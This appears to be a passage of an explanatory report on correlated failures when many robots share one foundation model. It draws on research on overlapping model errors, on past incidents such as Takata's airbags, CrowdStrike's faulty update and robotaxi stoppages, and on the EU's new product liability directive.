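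The firm that hires second bears the loss. Under the shared ranking, it gets the runner-up on a list that may be wrong, instead of assessing the remaining candidates independently. If the algorithm is only a little better than human judgment, losing that second opinion does more harm than the extra accuracy does good. A nearly perfect algorithm would still benefit both firms.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to robots, because they don't choose from a shared pool. When a humanoid picks up a glass in one home, the humanoid next door has the same glasses to choose from as before. But the conflict between private and collective interest still applies. A robot maker that switches to the shared model benefits from its own lower failure rate and has no reason to consider how many robots it adds to a possible mass failure.

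Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with shared parts fail the same people. They measured

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if the systems failed independently)

where the denominator is the product of the systems' failure rates. An H of 1 means no more overlap than chance, and a higher value means that the systems tend to fail the same people.

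Their first tests examined shared training data. They used records of 1,000 German loan contracts to train models for two credit predictions, and American census data to train models that predict employment, income and health insurance. In one condition, the models for the different tasks all learned from the same people. In the other, each model learned from different people drawn from the same source. Across three datasets (the third is in an appendix) and four types of model, sharing the data generally raised H, though not always. Error rates in the two conditions were almost identical, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The overlap was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where H stayed near 1.

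The tests of shared foundation models gave mixed results. In the image tests, the researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models learned from scratch. Others started from CLIP, a foundation model for images and text, which the researchers either retrained in full ("finetuning") or left unchanged, training only a simple classifier on top ("probing"). The researchers expected the models trained from scratch to overlap least, but they overlapped most, followed by the probed models and then the finetuned ones. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs that the models trained from scratch had all learned.

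For text, the researchers adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks, including ones on film reviews and hate speech. Probing again produced the most overlap in failures. A third method, BitFit, leaves 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, yet it produced about as much overlap as finetuning, which can change all of them. The number of shared parameters is therefore a poor measure of how much two products' failures will overlap.

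These results come from classifiers, not robots, but they suggest that a robot maker that freezes the supplier's model and trains only a small part on top will share more failures with its competitors than one that retrains the whole model. They also suggest that building separate models does not always bring diversity. Three robot makers that train from scratch on the same public demonstrations could have more faults in common than three that adapt a broad foundation model.

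Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider monoculture less harmful than its critics do. The best-known objection is that someone rejected by a shared algorithm will be shut out everywhere. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work whether firms use one algorithm or many. That reply is sound for hiring, but it doesn't apply to robot accidents, because their number isn't fixed. If every robot misjudges the position of a person in a wheelchair, that person is at risk at home, in the hospital and in a shop, and nobody else is safer as a result.

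### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using models from different suppliers limits the damage only if those models fail in different situations. The largest measurements of this come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

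Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because some applicants are a poor match for the job.

Later work supports this. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models trading in a simplified market, found that two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Using more suppliers therefore did little to reduce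 the main source of correlation.

All these figures need a baseline for how hard the questions are. As Jo points out, researchers usually classify questions as hard because many models get them wrong, so the same data can be read as evidence of hard questions or of monoculture. An injured person is harmed either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because changing suppliers won't help if the task is hard for every model.

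The percentages for language models don't apply to robots, because multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers while a robot arm can go wrong in countless ways. The finding that separate models have similar weak points probably does apply, since the 14 robot models that Zhang and colleagues tested had much the same ones. Separate robot models would still need a common trigger to fail on the same day.

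### The case for sharing

The strongest argument for a shared model is that it may be better. If one supplier can spend more on data and testing than ten robot makers could separately, every robot fails less often. That reduces everyday accidents, which make up most of the total.

Sharing can also reveal rare faults sooner. If a fault causes one accident per million robot-days, a maker with 1,000 robots would wait an average of 1,000 days for the first accident, while ten such makers that pool their reports would wait 100 days. Without pooling, each maker would learn of the fault only from its own accident, so it would take ten accidents instead of one for all of them to learn of it. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that hiring discrimination is easier to detect and correct when the outcomes come from a single algorithm than when they come from many interacting ones.

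The repair can then reach every product, though more slowly with open weights, because each maker has to adopt it separately. Makers don't automatically pool their reports either. The three firms with the glass problem had no reason to tell each other or the supplier about it. A country that allows a shared model without any shared reporting takes on the larger risk and loses much of the benefit that would offset it.

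### One better model or five separate ones

Suppose five makers, each with 2,000 robots, could either build their own models or share one that fails half as often. β is 0.1 in both cases. If each builds its own, a common event hits only one maker's robots, unless the five models share a cause of failure.

| | Expected failures in ten years | Chance of a day with 2,000 or more | Chance of a day with all 10,000 |
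|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, half the failure rate | 1,830 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Five separate models, no causes in common | 3,650 | 17% | practically none |
| Five separate models, half of each one's common events hit all five | 3,650 | 10% | 1.8% |

The shared model causes much less harm on average than separate models do. It even makes a day with thousands of failures less likely, because only one model can go wrong and it does so less often. But its worst day is five times as large.

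How much that matters depends on how harm grows with the number of robots that fail at once. With the five separate models in the second row, common events happen ten times as often, but each affects a fifth as many robots. Counting only these events, separate models are the better choice if a day with 10,000 failures is more than ten times as bad as a day with 2,000. That is not the case when the failures are spilled tea. It could be the case for hospital robots, if neighboring hospitals can cover for 2,000 machines but not for 10,000. An insurer might also survive the smaller loss but not the larger one.

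The third row shows that separate models lose their advantage when half of each model's common events strike all five. Total failure is then as likely as with the shared model, and everyday failures are still twice as frequent. The measurements of language models suggest that some overlap is likely, but nobody has measured it for events that disable whole robot fleets.

The comparison assumes that the better model halves every kind of failure. If the supplier's extra work removes everyday mistakes but leaves the risk of a bad update unchanged, the chance of a total failure stays at 3.6%. A robot maker should therefore ask about the model's error rate and, separately, about how the supplier releases updates.

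### A second model as backup

A maker could also put two models in the same robot, so that one checks or replaces the other. If each fails at one task in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail at one task in 10,000. If a tenth of each model's failures have a common cause, both fail at about one task in 925, so the backup cuts failures about ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before foundation models. In "N-version programming", several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority result. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another.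 After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

Of the programs, 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared faults. For example, several students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One explanation the researchers offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work alone still make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless.

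In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Their 48 programs failed together in 429 cases, against 115 expected. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the worst result from 10,469 to 419. It removed the errors of a single bad program, but not a mistake that two of the three shared. Many programs had used the wrong circle in the same geometric calculation.

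*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five solutions achieved a little over 40% of the improvement possible if their failures had been independent, and less than 30% when one model had written them all. Using different suppliers therefore helps, but much less than it would if their models failed independently. Voting can even do worse than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right and the best single model got 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

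*Monoculture Robust Learning* separates errors caused by the randomness of training, which a second model trained on the same data may avoid, from errors caused by gaps in the data, which it will repeat. If one demonstration in 10,000 involves a glass cup, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none, in which case every model trained on that sample would lack experience with glass cups.

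Voting between models is also awkward for robots, because a task usually has many correct movements. Two sound models may steer the hand around opposite sides of a cup, and the average of their movements would knock it over. Comparing the models is more useful for detecting disagreement, so that the robot can stop, provided that stopping is safe at that moment. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two programs controlled the wing flaps and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. They also describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its programs disagreed.

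The alarm doesn't sound when both models make the same mistake. In the hospital, a second vision model from another supplier might also count the glass vial that isn't in the drawer. A scale under the drawer would avoid this mistake because it detects vials by weight rather than by sight.

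## Recorded cases of one fault affecting many machines

Robots that run on foundation models are too new to have much of an accident record. Cars, office computers and robot vacuums have longer records, which include several cases where a single fault disabled or endangered thousands or millions of machines.

### Takata's airbag inflators

Takata, a Japanese company, sold airbags to carmakers around the world. In a crash, a propellant inside the airbag's inflator burns in a fraction of a second and fills the bag with gas. In the late 1990s Takata's American subsidiary began developing inflators that burned ammonium nitrate, an unstable compound, in a form the company presented as safe. In 2015 Takata was the world's second-largest supplier of airbag systems, with more than 20% of sales, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, in which the company admitted fraud.

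Heat and humidity slowly degrade the propellant. If the car then crashes, the inflator can burst under too much pressure and throw metal fragments at the people inside. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) reports that the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and lists at least 400 people as allegedly injured.

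The carmakers set safety requirements and usually insisted on a passing test report before Takata could supply a part, but Takata's subsidiary ran the tests. The company admitted that from about 2000 it knew some inflators did not meet the carmakers' specifications and that some had burst during testing. Executives removed or altered the bad results before the reports went out, a practice they called "XX-ing" the data. A robot maker that relies on its supplier's published success rates is in a similar position. Even if the supplier is honest, the robot maker can't see which tests the supplier never ran.

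Takata publicly acknowledged the defect about 15 years after those first bad results. *U.S Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects* (2015) records that the company did so in May 2015, at the government's insistence, and that the number of vehicles due for recall then rose to nearly 34 million. As Takata declared more groups of inflators defective, the number reached about 37 million in 2018 and 41.6 million in 2019. NHTSA counts about 67 million recalled airbags in the United States, in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) gives 67 million as the number of vehicles, but NHTSA's figure is for airbags, and many cars have more than one. The same article reports that two dozen carmakers have recalled more than 100 million vehicles worldwide.

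Repairs were slow. NHTSA had the carmakers start with the airbags most likely to burst, and set the end of 2017 as the first deadline. All 12 carmakers with vehicles in the most urgent groups missed it. WHDH, a Boston television station, reported that some of the early replacement parts also came from Takata and that Honda had to recall them. Twelve years after the first recall, more than 4.8 million vehicles still had defective inflators, according to figures from the vehicle-history firm Carfax cited by Dealership Guy, a car-trade news site.

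### What Takata's bankruptcy left for others

In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud. American sentencing guidelines called for a fine of between $771 million and $1.54 billion, but prosecutors settled for $25 million because Takata could not afford both a fine in that range and compensation for its victims. It agreed to pay $975 million in compensation, of which $850 million was for carmakers and $125 million for injured people. The carmakers' share comes to less than $8.50 per vehicle recalled worldwide.

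Takata's American business filed for bankruptcy on 25 June 2017. Milbank (2018), a law firm, reports that the filing listed debts of $10 billion to $50 billion against assets of $1 billion to $10 billion. Key Safety Systems, a unit of a Chinese group (The Star, *Judge approves Takata's US bankruptcy plan*, 2018), bought most of the company. *Takata Bankruptcy Settlement Agreement Approved* puts the price at $1.6 billion. It did not buy the defective inflator business. According to Davis Polk's *Advice to Volkswagen on the global restructuring of Takata*, the production lines for those inflators went into a trust, which would use them to make replacement kits for carmakers.

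The carmakers agreed to add up to $130 million to the compensation for injured people, and they also provide free repairs. Although Takata had deceived them, they paid for much of the damage because they were solvent and their names were on the cars. The outcome could be worse for a robot maker with a foreign model supplier. Takata had a subsidiary in Michigan and factories worth selling, whereas a firm that publishes open weights may have no assets in the country.

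The case is still open. On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, the trustee of the victims' compensation fund, wrote to officials in 56 American states and territories and asked them to make the repair a condition for renewing a car's registration, passing a safety inspection or transferring ownership. Carmakers often lose track of a car once its first owner sells it, and makers of household robots would have the same difficulty.

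### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose program, Falcon, monitors business computers for attacks. The company regularly sends out small files that define what Falcon looks for. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed millions of computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule introduced that February. The rule type had 21 fields to compare with data from the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. In the company's 12 automated test cases, and in the first rules it sent to customers, the last field contained a "wildcard", which accepts anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. One of the July rules required a specific value in that field, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing value.

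CrowdStrike used a separate program to check new files before release. The program approved this file because it was also written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. The hospital's second vision model might repeat the first one's mistake in a similar way.

The faulty CrowdStrike file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In that time it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that this was less than 1% of all Windows devices by Microsoft's count, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines. About 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working. An organization with mixed systems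 therefore kept some of its machines running. A second robot model would bring the same benefit if it did not share the first one's faults.

CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. It now sends new rules to a small group of machines first and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Outside certification had not helped either, because Microsoft's program tests each version of Falcon with the files current at the time. The certificate for the February version could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote in July. Similarly, a safety test that a robot passes in spring does not cover a new checkpoint it receives in autumn.

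Customers bore the losses first. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at $500 million and sought damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

Robotaxi fleets are a closer comparison to domestic robots, because the cars move among people and every car in a fleet runs the same driving system. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco (Hoodline, 2025), and cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at intersections. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride across the city.

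Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally send the company a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that, according to Waymo, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during a power outage but sent too many requests at once. The company could not keep up, and cars waited in the road for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks.

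By Waymo's account, each car behaved more or less as its engineers had designed it to. The common weakness was the company's limited capacity to answer requests for help, which no test of a single car would have revealed. Household robots that call a human operator or a remote planner in uncertain situations would have the same weakness if a blackout, storm or other event made thousands of them call at once.

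Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. On 23 December, three days after the failure, it announced a software update that would give the whole fleet more information about regional power cuts. This was very fast compared with the Takata case, but the update dealt only with the emergency that had just happened. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

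The stoppage in Wuhan, in central China, was more dangerous. On 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of the road. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). GDN Online quotes a traffic officer's estimate of at least 100 cars, and Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a man surnamed Lu describes sitting on a ring road with trucks speeding past on both sides while the car's help line kept hanging up. Police reported no injuries, although Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Many machines are designed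 to stop after any fault because stopping is assumed to be safe, but on the ring road it left passengers exposed to fast traffic.

The police blamed a "system failure", which could mean the driving software, a server or the network. The Wuhan case therefore shows that a whole fleet can stop at once, but it isn't evidence about learned models in particular. The failure also affected Baidu's competitors. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that the authorities prevented firms from adding new autonomous vehicles to their fleets, and that Baidu's shares fell 3.9% while its rivals' fell by less.

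### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

The household case began when Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his robot vacuum, a Romo made by the Chinese company DJI, with a video-game controller. With the help of an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers then treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes.

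The fault was in the servers, not in any individual vacuum. They checked that a token was genuine but not which vacuum it belonged to. Romo stored its room maps on the device, which DroneXL (2026) had welcomed at launch, but this did not protect the live camera feed. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the problem itself in late January 2026, that some of its power stations had it too, and that it found no evidence of misuse of customers' data. The statement also lists three security certifications that Romo already holds, but certifying a device evidently does not guarantee that the server behind it is secure.

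DJI fixed the security flaw on 11 February without owners having to do anything, according to Notebookcheck. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that the company paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery and had fixed another flaw, in the vacuum's PIN code, by late February.

As in Wuhan, the consequences spread to other firms. In July 2026 the United States barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from its market, and Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* notes that this incident was part of the government's evidence. The rule applies to robots made in any foreign country, even by firms that have never had such a flaw. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) places the affected vacuums in American homes, apparently by mistake. TechSpot points out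 that Romo was not on sale in the United States, and Deseret News (2026) quotes the government's wording as "homes around the world".

### No known case of a shared robot model failing across brands

The American government cited two other robot incidents in support of its rule. In September 2025, researchers or attackers could take over robots from the Chinese maker Unitree and use them to look for other robots nearby. An April 2025 report described a possible built-in backdoor in foreign-made four-legged robots. Like the Romo flaw, both concern unauthorized access. None of the three involved a model misjudging what it saw or choosing a bad movement.

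As of early December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented incident in which robots of several brands failed because they shared a foundation model. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable models are still in trials or limited to selected partners, so there have been few chances for such a failure. It would also be hard to recognize. When Takata's airbag inflators burst, they left metal fragments, and investigators could see who had made the part. If a robot scalded someone at home and another lost a vial in a hospital, investigators could connect the two incidents only if they knew that both robots started from the same checkpoint.

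### Why a faulty model is harder to inspect than a faulty part

Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles in November 2026, before any of their recalled inflators had burst. These inflators contained a drying agent that the earlier ones lacked. CBT News reports that when NHTSA began to study this type, it saw no present safety risk but wanted more research on the long term. Testing groups have since analyzed inflators and simulated how they age, and they found early signs of decay. This decay can be found by testing because it is physically present in the part, whether or not the car crashes. It also varies with climate, and Honda limited its recall to cars from 14 states and territories with high heat, humidity or large swings in temperature.

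A model's weights don't degrade with age, so the copy in a five-year-old robot is identical to the one that passed the tests. If it handles glass badly now, it did so on the first day. The fault shows up only in how the robot behaves in certain situations, so someone has to create those situations in a laboratory or simulator to find it. CrowdStrike's engineers missed one field out of 21, but a robot's camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and nobody can test every combination. Suppliers also can't use climate to identify the robots most at risk, because the risk depends on what is in each home or ward, which the deployer knows and the supplier usually doesn't.

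A repair to a robot's model is also harder to verify than a repair to conventional software. CrowdStrike traced its crash to a missing value, supplied the value, added a check and could then state that the same failure would not happen again. Engineers can rarely trace a robot's clumsiness with glass to particular weights, so they retrain the model, measure whether it does better and check for negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong). There is also no single defective part to replace, because each firm's adaptation may have changed the fault.

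A faulty model is easier to investigate and correct than a faulty airbag. Engineers who have the robot's recorded camera images and sensor readings can run the same weights on them as often as they like, whereas an inflator can burst only once. A company can also send a correction over a network, as DJI did, while millions of drivers still have to take their cars to a dealer, although much of this second advantage disappears with open weights.

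## Who is liable under the European Union's new product rules

Robot makers in the European Union will soon be liable for defects in the models they get from suppliers, much as carmakers paid for Takata's defective airbags. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. This is called strict liability. Software now counts as a product, so someone injured because a robot's model was defective can claim from the robot maker, the model's supplier, or both.

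### When and where the rules apply

The directive covers products placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the Union, from 9 December 2026. Its original text said "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive it replaces applied only to products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a robot first sold on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". Robots placed on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

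The 27 member states must transpose the directive, meaning turn it into national law, by 9 December. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the international law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and the firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. The parliamentary vote had been scheduled for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). In Austria the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

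A directive binds governments, not companies, so in a state that misses the deadline, a victim can't rely on it directly against a robot maker. The courts there have to apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

### Software as a product, however it is supplied

Article 4(1) lists software among products but doesn't define it. Recital 13 is one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles and guide courts in reading them. It counts AI systems as software and treats their developers as manufacturers, whether the software is stored on a device, accessed over a network or sold as a service. So in principle the rules cover a planner on a remote server, licensed weights on the robot and open weights, although some open-source software is exempt.

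Recital 13 excludes mere information, and a supplier could argue that model weights are information rather than software because a checkpoint is a file of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it. That argument looks weak once the weights are in a robot, because under Article 4(4) any item built into a product or connected to it is a component, whether tangible or intangible.

A supplier of a remote model might argue instead that it provides a service, since the directive does not cover services as such. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes to distinguish products from services by who uses the software. The institute is an independent non-profit whose earlier drafts, by its own account, influenced the directive. It compares the buyer of a car, who uses a product, with a taxi passenger, who receives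 a service. For software, it would look at who chose the program for the job, who decides when it runs, who gives it instructions or data, and who first checks the output. The institute calls this view tentative until the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, rules.

The distinction matters less for robots, because Article 4(3) and (4) also treat as a component any "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. If a humanoid can't plan a task without a service running on its supplier's server, that service is legally part of the humanoid, even if the server is on another continent. An internet connection is not part of the product, but recital 17 adds that a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection drops, which could cover a robot that stops while holding a pan of hot water.

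### When the model is within the robot maker's control

The robot maker is liable for a defective component if the component became part of the robot within the maker's control. Under Article 4(5), the maker's control covers anything it builds in itself and anything it authorizes or consents to, including updates from someone else. A firm therefore has control if it installs a downloaded checkpoint in its humanoid or lets the supplier send new weights directly to its customers' robots.

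If an owner replaced the model with another one from the internet, the robot maker would not be liable for the new model unless it had consented to the change. Under Recital 18, a maker doesn't consent merely by making such a change technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. The victim could claim from the supplier of the replacement model. The robot maker might still be liable for its own part of the machine, for example if the safety layer could not cope with a model that the maker should have expected people to install.

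A firm can also become a manufacturer by adapting a checkpoint. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. This changes little for a robot maker, which is already liable for the whole robot. But a hospital that retrained the model in its delivery robots without the maker's consent could take on a manufacturer's liability without realizing it.

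The European Law Institute notes that software can be a component of other software, so liability can also extend further up the supply chain. If a defect in GR00T N1.7's Qwen backbone caused a robot accident, the victim could in principle claim from Alibaba as well as from NVIDIA and the robot maker.

### How a court decides whether the robot was defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts apply this standard objectively, based on the safety the public at large may expect rather than what the victim expected or what the engineers thought achievable. Article 7(2) lists circumstances for the court to consider. Those relevant to robots include reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, the effect of other connected products, and the needs of the people it is meant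 for. A humanoid sold to older people therefore has to be safe for someone who reacts slowly or can't step back.

Under Recital 31, a warning does not make an unsafe product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A line in the manual about "reduced accuracy with transparent objects" would therefore not protect the maker of a robot that serves tea. If the supplier later releases a checkpoint that handles glass well, Article 7(3) prevents the victim from using that fact alone to prove that the earlier version was defective.

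The European Law Institute sees an advantage in the definition because a court can look at how software behaves without examining its code or comparing it with a hypothetical correct version. This helps with learned models, where there may be no faulty line to find. But the institute also cautions that errors are normal in software and that the public is not entitled to expect absolute safety. A 96% success rate is not enough to determine whether a VLA is defective, because a dropped sock and a spilled kettle would each count as one failure.

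Commentators disagree about whether a court may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, or against the cost of making it safer. The institute expects the dispute to last until the Court of Justice decides it. If courts can weigh benefits, the maker of a clumsy home-help robot could defend it by pointing to the falls it prevents. That evidence would help the maker much less if only the victim's legitimate expectations counted.

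### Which harms count

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive doesn't cover damage to the defective robot itself, to property used exclusively for work, or to data used for professional purposes. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Member states can't cap the total. Januschewsky notes that Austrians will no longer have to bear the first 500 euros of property damage themselves.

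Several of the losses in earlier cases would therefore fall outside the directive. It would not cover Delta's losses from the CrowdStrike crash, because they were a company's financial losses. The flaw in DJI's vacuums exposed people's homes to a stranger, but the directive does not list a breach of privacy by itself as a harm, and it covers lost or corrupted data but not leaked data. Victims would have to rely on data-protection law or some other claim.

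### Updates, learning and the passage of time

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. Article 11(2) removes this defense if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control: a related service, software (including updates), the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification. Under recital 19, control lasts as long as the manufacturer can send updates, directly or through another firm. A robot maker is therefore liable if a new checkpoint, sent two years after the sale, makes the robot fail at something it used to do correctly. The maker is also liable for what the robot learns on the job if it designed the robot to keep learning.

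The directive doesn't require anyone to publish updates, but if a maker could have corrected a dangerous fault and didn't, it can't use the fact that the fault appeared late as an excuse. If the owner failed to install an available update, the court may reduce the compensation.

These rules can treat the model's supplier and the robot maker differently. A supplier that runs the model as a remote service keeps control of it, but one that releases open weights can't change the copies already in robots, so a court would probably judge its model as it stood on release. The robot maker can still update those robots and remains responsible for them. If research published in 2028 reveals a weakness in a 2026 checkpoint, the duty to respond may fall entirely on the robot maker, even though it understands the model less well than the supplier does.

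The right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Product-safety law defines what is substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a change is substantial under Article 4(18) if it affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or alters or increases an existing one. Replacing the model in a fenced-off warehouse robot so that the robot can work among people could meet both conditions.

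Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update made after the new rules start to apply in December 2026 may bring an older product under them. The directive supports this for substantial modifications, whether or not they arrive as updates, but under recital 58 smaller updates leave the product's original liability period unchanged. Robot makers that later replace the foundation model in machines sold before December 2026 should assume that the new rules may apply.

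### Claiming from both companies

Article 8(1) makes the robot maker liable for the whole robot, including the model. The model supplier is also liable if the model was defective and made the robot defective. When both are liable, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can sue either or both and recover the full amount from whichever can pay, though not twice. A firm that puts its own brand on a robot built by someone else also counts as a manufacturer.

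The robot maker can't defend itself by blaming the model. The model's supplier can't rely on the "no warranty" clause in most downloadable models' licenses, because Article 15 prevents contracts from limiting liability toward the injured person. The clause may still affect what the two companies owe each other.

If the supplier is outside the Union, the victim may also be able to claim from an importer or an authorized representative. Suing the robot maker alone will often be simpler, since its name is on the machine and it has an office in the country. The robot maker can then try to recover its payment from the supplier.

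### The supplier's defenses

The supplier has to prove any defense it uses. It may first argue, under Article 11(1)(a), that it never placed its model on the Union market. This won't work if it licensed the model to a robot maker in Germany. But an American supplier that licensed its model to a Chinese robot maker, which then shipped finished robots to Europe, could argue that only the robot maker supplied anything in the Union. The directive makes component manufacturers liable without specifying where they must have delivered the component, so courts will have to settle the point. Charging nothing for the model is not a defense in itself, because free supply in the course of business also counts.

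Under Article 11(1)(c), the supplier could argue that the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the model, and blame the robot maker's further training. This argument is plausible, because adaptation can create faults. The obvious test is to give the original and adapted checkpoints the same camera images and compare the results. If both misjudge the glass, the defense is weak. If only the adapted one does, the robot maker probably introduced the fault. But a general checkpoint may not work on the robot at all before adaptation, in which case the comparison shows little.

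A supplier could also avoid liability under Article 11(1)(d) by showing that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. This defence is unlikely to apply when a robot misjudges a glass, because a law is unlikely to require that error.

The defense in Article 11(1)(f) is only for makers of components. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the robot's defectiveness is due to the robot's design or to instructions that the robot maker gave the supplier. The second ground can apply when a factory makes a bolt to a customer's drawing, but it rarely applies to a foundation model, because the supplier trains the model before it knows who will use it. An exception is a version that the two firms developed together.

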